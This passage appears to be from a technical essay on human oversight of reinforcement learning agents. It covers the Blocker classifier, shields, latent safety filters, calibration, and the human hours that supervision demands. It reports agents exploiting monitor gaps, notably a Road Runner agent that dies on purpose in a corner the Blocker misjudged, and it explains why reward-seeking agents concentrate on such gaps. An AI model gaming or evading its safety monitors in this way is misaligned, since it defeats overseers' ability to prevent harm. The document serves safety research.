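The experiment changed all of this at once, so it can't show how much each difference contributed. It also put the reward teachers at a disadvantage. Their guidance did not cover moves from one place to another, while corrections covered every action. The learner also used a simplified form of Q-learning. Its update used the highest value in the current state instead of the next state, so the value of finishing the cake never spread to earlier steps. Senft and colleagues did this so that the robot would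 learn only from its teacher, and they acknowledge that ordinary Q-learning would have performed better. They report that only one person in 13 failed to teach the task in Thomaz and Breazeal's study, where participants knew more about machine learning.

The robot also learns little about danger from SPARC. SPARC records only executed actions, so when the teacher corrects a proposed action, that action's entry stays at zero. In a state the teacher has never dealt with, every entry is zero, so the robot cannot distinguish a harmless action from a disastrous one.

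### What a correction demands of the teacher

A teacher who corrects actions has to know what the robot should do. Senft and colleagues gave every participant a sheet explaining how to bake the cake. The teacher also has to work out which action the robot is proposing from its glance at an object, and respond within two seconds.

A teacher who misses that deadline rewards the mistake. Suppose the agent is in cell 33 of the lava grid, with α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and all entries at zero, and proposes a pointless move to the left. If the teacher lets it pass, SPARC's update raises the entry for "left" to 0.125, and the agent will propose it again. One correction then raises "down" to 0.31, which is enough for the agent to prefer it. After four missed proposals, however, "left" stands at 0.464 and one correction raises "down" only to 0.459, so the teacher has to correct the agent twice. Senft and colleagues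 saw robots get stuck in loops when successive actions cancelled each other out, such as moving left and then right, and the teacher had to step in.

In *Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks*, Koert, Kircher and colleagues (2020) had 20 inexperienced people teach a real robot two tasks. People could replace an action the robot proposed or simply reject it, which was easier. They could also rate actions afterwards and reward subgoals. Koert and colleagues designed the second task so that some of the human input would be wrong. After an initial phase, the robot could question advice that conflicted with what it had learned and suggest something else. This let it make progress despite the errors, but some people did not accept being questioned, particularly those who did not understand how the robot learned.

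A robot can reasonably question advice about which action works best, since it can compare the advice with its own results. It has less reason to question a safety veto. If its supervisor has always kept it out of the lava, the robot has never seen what happens when it steps in, so it has no evidence that the supervisor is wrong.

Senft's group also tested SPARC with children playing an educational game with a robot. This setting is less predictable than the simulated kitchen, where baking a cake has known correct steps and the simulation waits for the teacher. Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019) report in *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance* that SPARC let the robot quickly learn to act on its own. Senft (2018) reports in *Teaching Robots Social Autonomy From In Situ Human Supervision* that the taught robot behaved much like one that a person controlled throughout,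 with similar educational results. Both the taught robot and the controlled one improved measures of the children's play by 10 to 30 percent compared with a passive robot. Those measures don't show how often a supervisor would still have wanted to stop the taught robot.

### Ratings that drift

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, used recordings of 50 people who had watched agents learn three games and rated them continuously for five or ten minutes per game. When they grouped short stretches of play by visual similarity, they found that the same person had often rated nearly identical stretches very differently at different times. They suggest that people praise any attempt early on and later expect results, which fits the experiment with the virtual dog. But inattention could also cause this inconsistency, and two stretches that look alike may come from different situations when the agent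 sees only part of its surroundings.

A person's rating standard may shift during training, so one method compares ratings only within five-second windows. Each window holds ten ratings, which give 45 pairs. For each pair, the program records which stretch of play the person rated higher, counting small differences as ties. If the person's standard has shifted since the last window, the shift affects both ratings in a pair, so the comparison still holds. The program then learns a reward function from these comparisons and uses it to continue training after the person has left. Removing the windows made the agents worse, which is some evidence that standards do shift over time.

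With the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests, this method beat one that learned from the raw ratings in all three games. With all 50 people, it did slightly worse in one game. Ji and Chen then trained a separate reward function for each person and let all 50 vote on every comparison. Agents trained on the votes did best in every game, and in two games they beat agents trained with expert-designed rewards.

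Comparing and voting both discard information that a safety supervisor would want to keep. A comparison within five seconds always favours the less bad of two stretches of behaviour, even if both are unacceptable. A vote can also discard the judgement of the one person who noticed a danger.

Ratings can also include too few examples of some judgements. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people sorted recorded behaviour into classes from worse to better, and some put only one recording in certain classes. The method still learned useful rewards, but if a class with one recording is the dangerous one, the learner has only one example of dangerous behaviour.

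### Asking people or waiting for them to speak

In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters who initiates feedback. In virtual reality, 44 people sorted crates beside a robot that carried crates back and forth, and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on whether it kept enough distance. The feedback prompt appeared for 21 of them after every third crate the robot delivered to a conveyor belt, while the other 23 could open it whenever they liked.

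People who were prompted for feedback gave it 9.2 times on average, compared with 5.2 for those who chose when to give it, with no clear difference in reported workload. But 93 percent of the prompted feedback was positive, compared with 78 percent of the unprompted feedback. Unprompted feedback was also much more closely related to how safe people said they had felt, and there was weak evidence that it was more closely related to how close the robot had come to hitting them.

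The design may have exaggerated the difference. The prompts came just as the robot finished a delivery, which invites approval, and a safety stop prevented every collision, so the distance was always literally "sufficient". But Coroiu and colleagues excluded four people who had given no feedback, and a robot that waits for people to speak would have learned nothing from them. The robot in this study followed a fixed program, so the experiment measured people's feedback but not what a robot would learn from it. Sessions lasted at most 15 minutes, too short to show how well people stay attentive over a working day.

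Teachers can also misjudge whether an agent is improving. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) reports two text classification experiments, one with online workers and one with computer science students, in which people thought the system had become more accurate over time when it had not. The amount of feedback they could give made no significant difference. If the same happens with a learning agent, a teacher may pay less attention or leave while the agent is still making its original mistakes.

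## Handing the veto to a program

Training can take millions of steps, far more than a person can watch. In their Atari experiments, Saunders and colleagues had a person veto actions for a few hours, then trained a classifier, called the Blocker, on those decisions and used it for all later vetoes. Unlike the table in Abel and colleagues' pruning program, a Blocker also classifies actions in states the person never saw, where it can be wrong.

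### From the person to the Blocker

The procedure had three phases. In the first, which lasted about 4.5 hours, a new agent started learning a slowed-down game while one of the researchers watched every frame and vetoed catastrophic actions. For each step, the program stored the screen image, the proposed action, and whether the person had vetoed it. The agent received a penalty for each vetoed action.

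The researchers then paused the game and trained the Blocker, a neural network that takes in the screen image and the proposed action and outputs a score for how likely the person would be to veto it. They had to choose the score above which it would block an action. Blocking a harmless action slows the agent's learning a little, but missing even one catastrophic action means the Blocker has failed. They therefore started with a very low threshold, which blocks anything faintly suspicious, and raised it only until the agent could learn the game.

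In the last phase, the game ran at full speed for 12 to 24 hours and the Blocker made every veto. It never retired.

Under this procedure, the agents caused no catastrophes in Pong, where the paddle was barred from the bottom of the screen, or in Space Invaders, where the barriers were off limits. Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand in each game. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as the catastrophe, the Blocker cut deaths fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. At that rate, agents still die about a thousand times in ten million frames.

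The Pong Blocker also worked with agents it had not been trained on. Saunders and colleagues attached it to actor-critic agents with different settings, to an agent that used a form of Q-learning, and to an agent they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The Blocker stopped every catastrophe, and the agents still mastered the game.

### Penalties without a veto

Saunders and colleagues tested whether a large penalty could replace the Blocker. They trained a comparison agent that went through the same human phase but afterwards received only penalties, with none of its actions blocked. In Pong, the penalty exceeded the agent's best total return by 46, so no reward gained through a catastrophe could outweigh it. (In Space Invaders, the algorithm clipped all rewards to +1 or −1, so the penalty couldn't be that large.) The comparison agent caused far fewer catastrophes than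 an agent with no oversight, but its catastrophe rate didn't seem to be falling to zero in any of the three games.

To find out why, the researchers went back to the agent protected by the Blocker and counted how often it still proposed a catastrophic action in Pong. They varied two things: whether the agent went on learning, and whether it drew its actions at random from its policy or always took the most probable one. These are the attempts per episode:

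| | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Actions drawn at random from the policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

The attempts stopped only when the agent was neither learning nor choosing at random. Random choice accounts for some of them, but removing it while the agent was still learning increased the number of attempts, probably because the policy kept drifting. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. If such an action briefly becomes the most probable one, an agent that always picks the most probable action will propose it every time.

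An agent with a table of values would not have this problem, because its entry for stepping into lava changes only when it takes that step again. A neural network uses the same weights for every situation, so an update for one situation slightly changes the outputs for others. As Saunders and colleagues explain in a later summary of the work, an agent that has learned to avoid a catastrophe stops receiving examples of it. Updates from other situations then gradually erase the lesson, until the agent tries the action again and has to relearn it. This is called *catastrophic forgetting*, a name that refers to the sudden loss of what the network had learned, whether or not an accident follows.

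The Blocker doesn't forget, because its weights stay fixed once it takes over. Some learners can also limit forgetting by training repeatedly on past accidents. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, kept unsafe steps in a separate store and drew half of each training batch from it, so that the rare accidents weren't lost among the safe steps. They credit this store with much of the drop in accidents for one of their agents, but that agent also had a Blocker, so the comparison doesn't isolate the store's effect.

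### The corner of the screen

In Road Runner, the agent could raise its score by dying. A death at the right moment sends the player back to repeat part of Level 1, where an agent that hasn't mastered Level 2 earns more points. Other researchers had already seen agents discover this trick. The Blocker was supposed to prevent it, but if it failed to recognise a fatal action, it neither vetoed the action nor penalised the agent.

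The first version worked well for a long time, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. Saunders and colleagues presume that the Blocker failed there because the position looks so different from others in the game. Earlier versions had failed in other ways, which agents had found by random exploration.

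They repaired the Blocker by correcting wrong labels in its 20,000 training frames, which took 20 minutes, and then retraining it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

The unfamiliar position can't have been the only problem, because correcting the labels helped even though the training data were otherwise the same. Some of the supervisor's vetoes, or failures to veto, had taught the Blocker the wrong thing. Anyone who labels thousands of frames will make some mistakes. Checking the labels was evidently well worth the 20 minutes it took, but it didn't prevent every death.

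### How the learner changes the Blocker's data

Engineers normally test a classifier on examples held back from its training data. This works if the classifier will later be used on the same kinds of cases. A Blocker won't be, because the agent it supervises keeps changing. The agent learns to reach new parts of the game and drops old habits, so the actions it proposes after ten million frames may have little in common with those from the first few hours.

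The vetoes also change the data. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left of the screen. After the supervisor had stopped it from shooting the left barrier a few times, it learned to stay to the left of that barrier, where it was not penalized. It then rarely went under the other two barriers, so the supervisor had few shots to veto there. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting enough examples this way would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes in the middle or on the right during the human phase, then returned to the normal starting position.

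The problem is worse when the agent gains reward from accidents. Suppose a Blocker misses one dangerous proposal in a thousand. If the agent gains nothing from accidents, about one dangerous attempt in a thousand gets through. If it does gain from them, it will return to whichever situation the Blocker misjudged, where every attempt gets through. The Blocker's average error rate on a test set is almost useless for predicting how often such an agent will get past it.

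Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back to do more labelling when the agent's behaviour starts to shift. They also give a formula for the hours of human labour a Blocker needs, and conclude that their version would need too many hours in most games. Their test with an agent that tried to enter the forbidden zone is a good way to look for gaps, but outside a simulation the agent would reveal a gap only by causing the accident.

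A Blocker could also keep learning without a person if its labels came from accidents. *Adaptive Supervisor* (Krzysztoń, 2018) tested this with a simulated car crossing a busy junction. After each crossing, the program labelled the car's recent actions as good if it had got across and bad if it had crashed. It overrode any action it wasn't confident was good, and it became stricter as it gained experience. By the end of 300 crossings, the car had about half as many collisions as it did without the program. But the program can't recognise a dangerous action until the car has crashed, and it may label harmless actions as bad because they came shortly before the real mistake.

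### Proving the rule in advance

Engineers write down a safety rule and a rough model of the environment, and before training, a program uses them to work out which actions to block. The resulting shield doesn't learn from examples. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* illustrates the method with a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither run dry nor overflow. Up to 1 litre per second flows out. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change.

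The program treats this as a game in which the controller sets the valve and an opponent picks the flows within those limits. It finds every state from which the controller can avoid failure whatever the opponent does. The shield then permits an action only if the action is certain to lead to another such state. For the tank, the game has 602 states and the computation takes less than a second.

The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. If the valve opens at 93, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow bring the level to 99, but from 94 it could reach 100. The shield also forbids closing the valve below 4 litres. Closing it at 4 leaves at least 1 litre after three seconds, while closing it at 3 could leave the tank empty.

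No agent can find a gap in this shield by exploring, because the proof covers every sequence of actions. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks no more than it has to, given the behaviour the model allows. Both guarantees depend on the model being accurate. If the inflow could actually reach 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102.

They also tested shields on the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. They added a rule against surfacing early without having rescued any divers. With the shield, the agent never broke either rule and scored as well as it did without it. The agent learned from the screen, but the shield read the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers directly from the simulator. The Blocker, by contrast, had only the images. A shield for Road Runner would need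 the positions of both characters and a model of how the Coyote moves.

Saunders and colleagues rejected hand-written safety programs for complex settings because accidents there are too varied to list. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that their method's main drawback is that it needs a model, but they consider this unavoidable because without one there is no way to know which actions are allowed. They are clearly right about the tank, but for a robot working among people, nobody has a model good enough for the proof to mean much.

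Recent work tries to reduce the prior knowledge a shield needs. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the environment's probabilities from samples and then assumes the worst values compatible with them. For example, if a robot slipped 10 times in 100 attempts, its true chance of slipping could be from about 4 to 16 percent, so the shield would assume 16 percent. After 1,000 slips in 10,000 attempts, the range narrows to between 9.4 and 10.6 percent, and the shield can allow more actions. In the paper's experiments, the shields kept agents safe in environments whose probabilities were unknown beforehand, and the agents earned more reward as the number of samples grew. However, collecting the samples can itself be dangerous.

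*ProSh* (2025) replaces more of the model with learning. Its shield relies on a learned estimate of risk, and its formal guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate, which is likely to be lowest early in training. The theory also covers only environments without randomness. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* keeps the hard guarantee and also uses the model to simulate safe actions a few steps ahead and find which best serves the task. In grid worlds, even a short look ahead could be enough to find the best route.

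### Looking ahead with a learned model

If nobody can write a model of the environment, the agent may be able to learn one. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) combined a learned model with a Blocker in two small grid worlds, one with fire to avoid and one with water. The agent first explored at random for 50 episodes and learned to predict the next state and reward. For the next 150 episodes it planned with this model, simulating many random action sequences and taking the first step of the best one. It then used its successful runs as a starting point for ordinary policy-gradient learning, which ran for another 1,000 episodes.

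A person vetoed actions for the first 1,000 steps, and a Blocker trained on those vetoes did so afterwards. These are the total catastrophes during training:

| | Fire grid | Water grid |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient only | 162 | 188 |
| Policy gradient with a Blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Planning first | 49 | 100 |
| Planning first, with a Blocker | 7 | 22 |

Planning helped the Blocker as well as the agent. On the water grid, a Blocker trained on 1,000 steps of the planning agent's behaviour agreed with the person on 89 percent of test cases, compared with 78 percent for one trained on the policy-gradient agent's. Prakash and colleagues think the planning agent provided a better mix of examples.

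They also stress that the first of these Blockers caught 100 percent of the dangerous actions in its test set. Its agent still fell into the water 22 times. The other Blocker caught 96 percent, and its agent fell in 157 times, not much better than the 188 falls without any Blocker. Accuracy on a test set from the human phase evidently didn't predict well how a Blocker would perform during the rest of training.

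In this system, the agent used the model to choose its actions, but the Blocker still judged one step at a time. Xu and colleagues had the Blocker check several steps ahead. Before each action, their program uses a learned model to simulate the agent's current policy, and the Blocker judges each simulated step. If any step looks too dangerous, a planner replaces the action while there is still time to avoid the danger.

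Their clearest test uses a simulated puck that has to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. Its top speed is 0.025 units per step. One version can brake by 0.025 per step, so it stops at once. The other can brake by only 0.002 per step and needs roughly 0.15 units to stop from full speed. The program looked one step ahead for the first puck and ten steps ahead for the second. At full speed, ten steps cover 0.25 units, which leaves the second puck enough room to stop.

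A Blocker that judged only the current step worked well with the fast-braking puck but failed with the slow-braking one and on three simulated robot tasks. Looking ahead cut accidents almost to zero with both pucks and reduced them on the robot tasks. Both methods used the same Blocker and the same planner for replacing actions, but the full look-ahead system also explored differently and penalized the agent for getting close to danger.

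This division of labour makes the supervisor's job easier. People labelled only contact with the obstacle as unsafe, which took about three hours for the puck and the robot arm and five for a four-legged robot. The model calculated how early the puck should brake. Accidents therefore no longer have to be locally avoidable, as they had to be in the Atari experiments, provided the model is accurate and predicts far enough ahead. Someone still has to know roughly how far ahead it needs to predict. The model also has to be learned from experience, and the published procedure starts with 100,000 steps of random actions without a safety check.

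### When the model is wrong

Since 2025, several groups have built *latent safety filters*, which apply the same idea to robots that work from camera images. A neural network called a world model compresses each image into a list of numbers, the latent state z, and predicts how it will change after an action. A classifier trained on labelled recordings gives each latent state a score l(z), which is negative if the state is a failure. The filter then learns a safety value

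V(z) = min( l(z), max V(z′) )

where the maximum runs over the available actions and z′ is the predicted next state. V is therefore the worst score the robot will meet if it does its best to stay safe. The car doing 70 mph at 60 metres from the wall has a positive l but already a negative V. If the proposed action leads to a state whose V is too low, the filter substitutes the safest action it knows.

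A world model can make wrong predictions about situations missing from its training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe one trained without examples of a car entering a certain forbidden area. It predicted that a car driving into the area would jump to a safe spot elsewhere, so a filter using this model would have let the car drive in. To prevent this, they train several networks to predict the next state and also treat strong disagreement between them as a failure. A filter like this would avoid the top corner of the Road Runner screen simply because it was unfamiliar.

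They tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one:

| | Stack fell | Task completed | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 41% | 58% | 0% |
| Filter for known failures only | 30% | 68% | 7% |
| Filter for known and unfamiliar failures | 20% | 72% | 38% |

Treating the unfamiliar as dangerous cut failures by a third compared with the older filter, but the new filter overrode far more actions. The robot still failed in one run in five and ran out of time in another 8 percent. That failure rate is far too high to meet the standard that Saunders and colleagues set for a catastrophe, and Seo and colleagues say the filter doesn't guarantee zero failures. After training on 720 recordings, 90 of which showed failures, the filter also helped a real robot arm play Jenga.

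Disagreement is also an unreliable warning, because networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car that crosses a slippery patch, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as it did in training. The networks' predictions still agreed, and the car hit an obstacle. The paper's own filter compares each prediction with what the camera shows one step later. The larger the recent errors, the wider the range of states it checks around the next prediction, and it acts on the lowest safety value in that range. On the slippery patch, it intervened early enough to steer the car away from the obstacle. It can react only after a prediction has failed, so it needs some distance between the first failed prediction and the accident. To allow for this, it starts each run at its most cautious.

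All these filters need a threshold, as the Blocker did. Saunders and colleagues set theirs by trial and error, but a method called *conformal calibration* guarantees that the filter lets through a new dangerous action with a probability of at most δ. The method takes n dangerous actions that were not used in training and sorts them by the filter's danger score. The filter then refuses every action that scores at least as high as the kth lowest, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. With 598 dangerous actions and δ = 0.02, the threshold is the eleventh lowest score.

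The strictest choice is k = 1, where the program refuses any action at least as suspicious as the least suspicious known dangerous one. With n examples of dangerous actions, this limits the probability of a miss to 1/(n + 1). Guaranteeing a probability of at most 1 in 10,000 therefore takes at least 9,999 examples, which is a lot to ask of a human supervisor.

A strict threshold can also make the robot useless if the filter's input leaves out the information needed to tell safe actions from dangerous ones. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures this effect by sorting recorded actions into groups that the filter cannot tell apart. If a group contains 90 safe actions and 10 dangerous ones, a filter that makes one decision per group has to refuse all 100 or accept all 100. To catch every dangerous action, any such filter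 must refuse at least the safe actions that share a group with a dangerous one.

Their test was a ball rolling through a maze with a block in a random place. The camera showed the block, but a world model trained only to predict what comes next did not retain it. About 96 percent of safe actions shared a group with a dangerous one. A separate network trained only on safety labels brought this down to about 45 percent. The filters they then ran could make finer distinctions within a group, and each had a threshold set for a 2 percent miss rate:

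| Source of the filter's input | Safe actions refused | Dangers from the block missed | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety network | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the ball also reached 72 percent of goals, but 48 percent of episodes ended in a collision, compared with 7 percent with the separate network. A filter can meet an overall target and still miss many dangers of one kind. The filter in the first row met its 2 percent target across all dangers but missed 15 percent of those caused by the block, because most dangers came from the walls. Using a separate network resembles an earlier choice by Saunders and colleagues, who gave their Blocker larger, colour images while the agent saw small grey ones.

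The guarantee also assumes that new dangerous actions resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Mootz and colleagues set their threshold using random actions and have not yet extended the guarantee to actions that a planner proposes.

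## Counting the human hours

Someone has to watch the agent until it has proposed enough dangerous actions to train a Blocker. In Pong this took about four hours. But in the 2018 version of their paper, Saunders and colleagues called constant human oversight "prohibitively expensive for current algorithms". They estimated the human time required with a short formula, which helps explain why a method that works for a few hours can fail over a long training run.

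### Watching until the danger turns up

The formula is

C = t × ρ × N

where C is the total time the person spends watching and t is the average time needed to judge one observation, meaning a state together with the action the agent proposes there. N is the number of dangerous actions the Blocker needs to see, and ρ is the number of observations the person judges for each dangerous one.

For Pong, Saunders and colleagues give t as 0.8 seconds, ρ as 166 and N as 120. The product is 15,936 seconds, or 4.4 hours, in which the person judged almost 20,000 observations to find 120 dangerous ones. That many examples were enough because the rule was simple, and they came quickly because a new agent often steers its paddle into the forbidden zone. The danger was also present from the start of the game, as in Space Invaders and Road Runner. Saunders and colleagues note that watching Road Runner until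 the agent reached the second level would have increased the labour by orders of magnitude.

After about 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to stay out of the zone, and ρ rose to around 100,000. An agent that had trained in a similar game might be this careful from the start. Collecting the same 120 examples from it would take 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or 111 days without a break. The agent might still need a Blocker, since nobody could be sure its caution would carry over completely to the new game.

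In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a building with many rooms, some of which have ledges. Saunders and colleagues imagined a rule against walking off a ledge and dying. They estimated that the algorithms of the time might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and the person would have to watch all of them. They put the fastest possible human judgement at 0.1 seconds. Even at that speed, the job takes 347 eight-hour days:

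| | Seconds per judgement | Observations to judge | Hours | Eight-hour days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, new agent | 0.8 | 19,920 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| Pong, careful agent | 0.8 | 12 million | 2,667 | 333 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, fastest possible | 0.1 | 100 million | 2,778 | 347 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, at the Pong speed | 0.8 | 100 million | 22,222 | 2,778 |

Many Atari agents choose a new action only on every fourth frame, which would leave a quarter as many actions to judge. Judging them would still take 87 days at ten judgements per second, or almost 700 days at the speed the person managed in Pong.

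### Why a safer agent costs more to supervise

The person sees a dangerous proposal about every 133 seconds with a new Pong agent, but only every 80,000 seconds, or 22 hours, with the careful agent. Each judgement is as easy as before, but nearly all of them now concern harmless actions.

The supervisor's penalties help teach the agent to avoid danger, as they did at the left barrier in Space Invaders. In Pong, the person finished collecting examples after about 20,000 observations, long before this avoidance mattered. If the Blocker had needed ten times as many examples, the agent would have been learning to avoid the danger zone while the person was still collecting them.

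Making the agent learn faster can increase or decrease the hours a person must supervise it. In Montezuma's Revenge, a faster learner would reach the last ledge sooner, so the person could stop earlier. In Pong, it would stop trying to enter the forbidden zone sooner, so the person would wait longer for examples of dangerous actions. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that explore aggressively at first, or training an agent in a simulator to look for catastrophes, so that the person sees many dangerous proposals early. This suits a supervisor who catches every dangerous proposal, but one who misses a few would allow more accidents because there would be more dangerous proposals to catch.

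The supervisor could also leave out the penalties during the human phase. The agent would then probably keep producing examples, but the Blocker would have to stop far more attempts later.

Another option, proposed by Saunders and colleagues, is to have the person explain what made an action catastrophic. This takes extra time but might let the Blocker learn from fewer examples. The extra time matters little when danger is rare. Spending a minute on each of 120 explanations adds two hours, which would lengthen a 4.4-hour job by almost half but a 2,667-hour job by less than 0.1%.

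### The cost of checking a Blocker

The formula covers the examples used to train a Blocker, but testing whether the Blocker works takes new examples. Although Saunders and colleagues did not estimate how many, combining their Pong numbers with a standard statistical rule gives a rough figure.

If a Blocker misses a fraction p of dangerous actions, the chance that it catches all of n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/p. A Blocker that catches all n test cases therefore has a miss rate below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. If the Pong Blocker were tested on another 120 dangerous actions and caught them all, we could conclude only that it misses fewer than about 2.5 percent, with the same confidence.

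That is not good enough for a long run. Even the careful Pong agent proposes about 100 dangerous actions in ten million frames, and a Blocker that missed 2.5 percent of them would let two or three through. To get the chance of any accident down to about 1 percent, the miss rate has to be 1 in 10,000. Showing this takes 30,000 dangerous cases without a single miss:

| Source of the test cases | Calculation | Watching without a break |
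|---|---|---|
| New agent | 0.8 × 166 × 30,000 seconds | 46 days |
| Careful agent | 0.8 × 100,000 × 30,000 seconds | 76 years |

If the Blocker misses one case during the test, the test needs about 47,000 cases to support the same claim. Conformal calibration needs a third as many examples, but its guarantee is an average over all the sets of examples it might have received, so a particular filter can do worse.

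The 46-day test takes less time because its cases come from a beginner agent. But only the Blocker's mistakes on actions the later agent proposes matter, and collecting those cases takes 76 years.

Almost all of that time is spent waiting for dangerous situations to occur. If a tester could set up 30,000 of them directly, for example by starting each one with the paddle just above the forbidden zone, judging them would take less than seven hours. But the test would then cover only the dangers the tester had thought of. In Road Runner, for example, nobody had anticipated that the agent would go to the top right corner to die until it did so.

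### How long a person can keep watching

All these figures depend on the supervisor being as quick and reliable in the last hour as in the first. Psychologists have been testing that assumption since the 1940s. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of this research, begins with Mackworth's 1948 experiments, in which people watched or listened for occasional signals and detected fewer after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging them to pay attention had no effect.

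According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, the decline typically happens within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* mentions a monotonous task in which detection fell by 15 percent in half an hour.

The early Pong agent's supervisor had about as much to do as the subjects in these experiments. The supervisor saw about 27 dangerous proposals an hour, and some of the classic performance curves come from tasks with about 30 signals an hour. Someone watching the careful agent would see one dangerous proposal in almost three eight-hour shifts.

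Psychologists still disagree about why detections fall. People may become worse at telling signals from non-signals, demand more certainty before they respond, or stop looking for a while. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment from the 1960s in which people saw a row of six discs every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger. Their ability to tell the difference did not decline over time, but they became more reluctant to report it, especially when targets were rare. Other experiments from the same decade found that this ability did decline.

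The cause matters when designing a veto. A supervisor who has become reluctant could be told to veto at the slightest doubt, since blocking a harmless action has little downside, but that instruction won't help a supervisor who isn't paying attention.

People also respond more slowly as a watch goes on, and a supervisor's veto may then come too late to prevent the action. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* cites the 1999 Paddington rail disaster in Britain, in which a slow response to a stop signal let a train run another 600 metres into the path of an oncoming one. Short breaks seem to help. In one of the experiments in Klein and Feltmate's review, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced both missed targets and slowing. Breaks on that schedule would add only about a tenth to the supervisor's hours.

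### Missing what hardly ever happens

People miss more of the targets they are looking for when those targets are rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50 percent to 1 percent quadrupled the share of targets people missed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40 percent or more of targets when they appear in a tenth of the images or fewer. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, and *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) notes that their real targets are present in well under 1 percent of cases.

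Dangerous proposals made up 0.6 percent of what the Pong supervisor saw. With the careful agent, they would make up 0.001 percent, or one in 100,000.

Searching a still image for a hidden object is harder than noticing a paddle near the bottom of the screen, so these miss rates don't carry over directly. Saunders and colleagues' supervisors let no catastrophe through in Pong or Space Invaders. But even a supervisor who misses only 1 percent of dangerous actions has about a 30 percent chance of catching all 120 that the Pong Blocker needed. Each miss causes an accident and also enters the training data as an example of a safe action.

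A human labeller's misses also limit what a test can prove. If the person labelling 30,000 test cases overlooks one dangerous action in a thousand, the test can't establish that the Blocker overlooks only one in ten thousand, because the Blocker may miss the same cases without anyone noticing. An independent check avoids this problem where one exists. In Pong, for example, a program could read the paddle's position from the game.

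Researchers have had little success in helping people find rare targets more reliably. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect stubborn. One group tried seven remedies, including making people search more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials with many targets and telling people how they had done. It also produced more false alarms, which are easier to tolerate when supervising a learning agent than at an airport, as long as the agent can still learn its task. Staged dangers may therefore be worth trying here. For breast screening, though, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen every image, an arrangement that would double the hours if used for supervision.

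Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of trials. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, better training in what to look for won't solve the problem.

### Reading a language model's training

The largest reinforcement learning runs today train language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. In each episode, the model typically attempts one problem, writing out its reasoning and an answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

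*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero with 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning. In each step, the model answered 32 questions 16 times each, which makes 512 episodes per step and 5,324,800 in all. NVIDIA's *Introducing Nemotron 3 Super* reports that the reinforcement learning for that 2026 model took about 1.2 million episodes in 21 kinds of environment. Many of them involved writing code or calling other software.

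How long a person would need to read all this depends on the length of the answers. DeepSeek describes reasoning of hundreds to thousands of tokens, with a limit of 32,768 per answer that it later doubled. The estimates below assume that a token is three quarters of a word, that a person reads 250 words a minute, and that a working year has 2,000 hours:

| | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Nemotron 3 Super |
|---|---|---|
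| Episodes | 5.3 million | 1.2 million |
| A glance of 0.8 seconds at each | 1,183 hours | 267 hours |
| Reading, at 1,000 tokens each | 133 working years | 30 working years |
| Reading, at 5,000 tokens each | 666 working years | 150 working years |

These are low estimates for a supervisor, who would have to check the mathematics and the code as well as read them.

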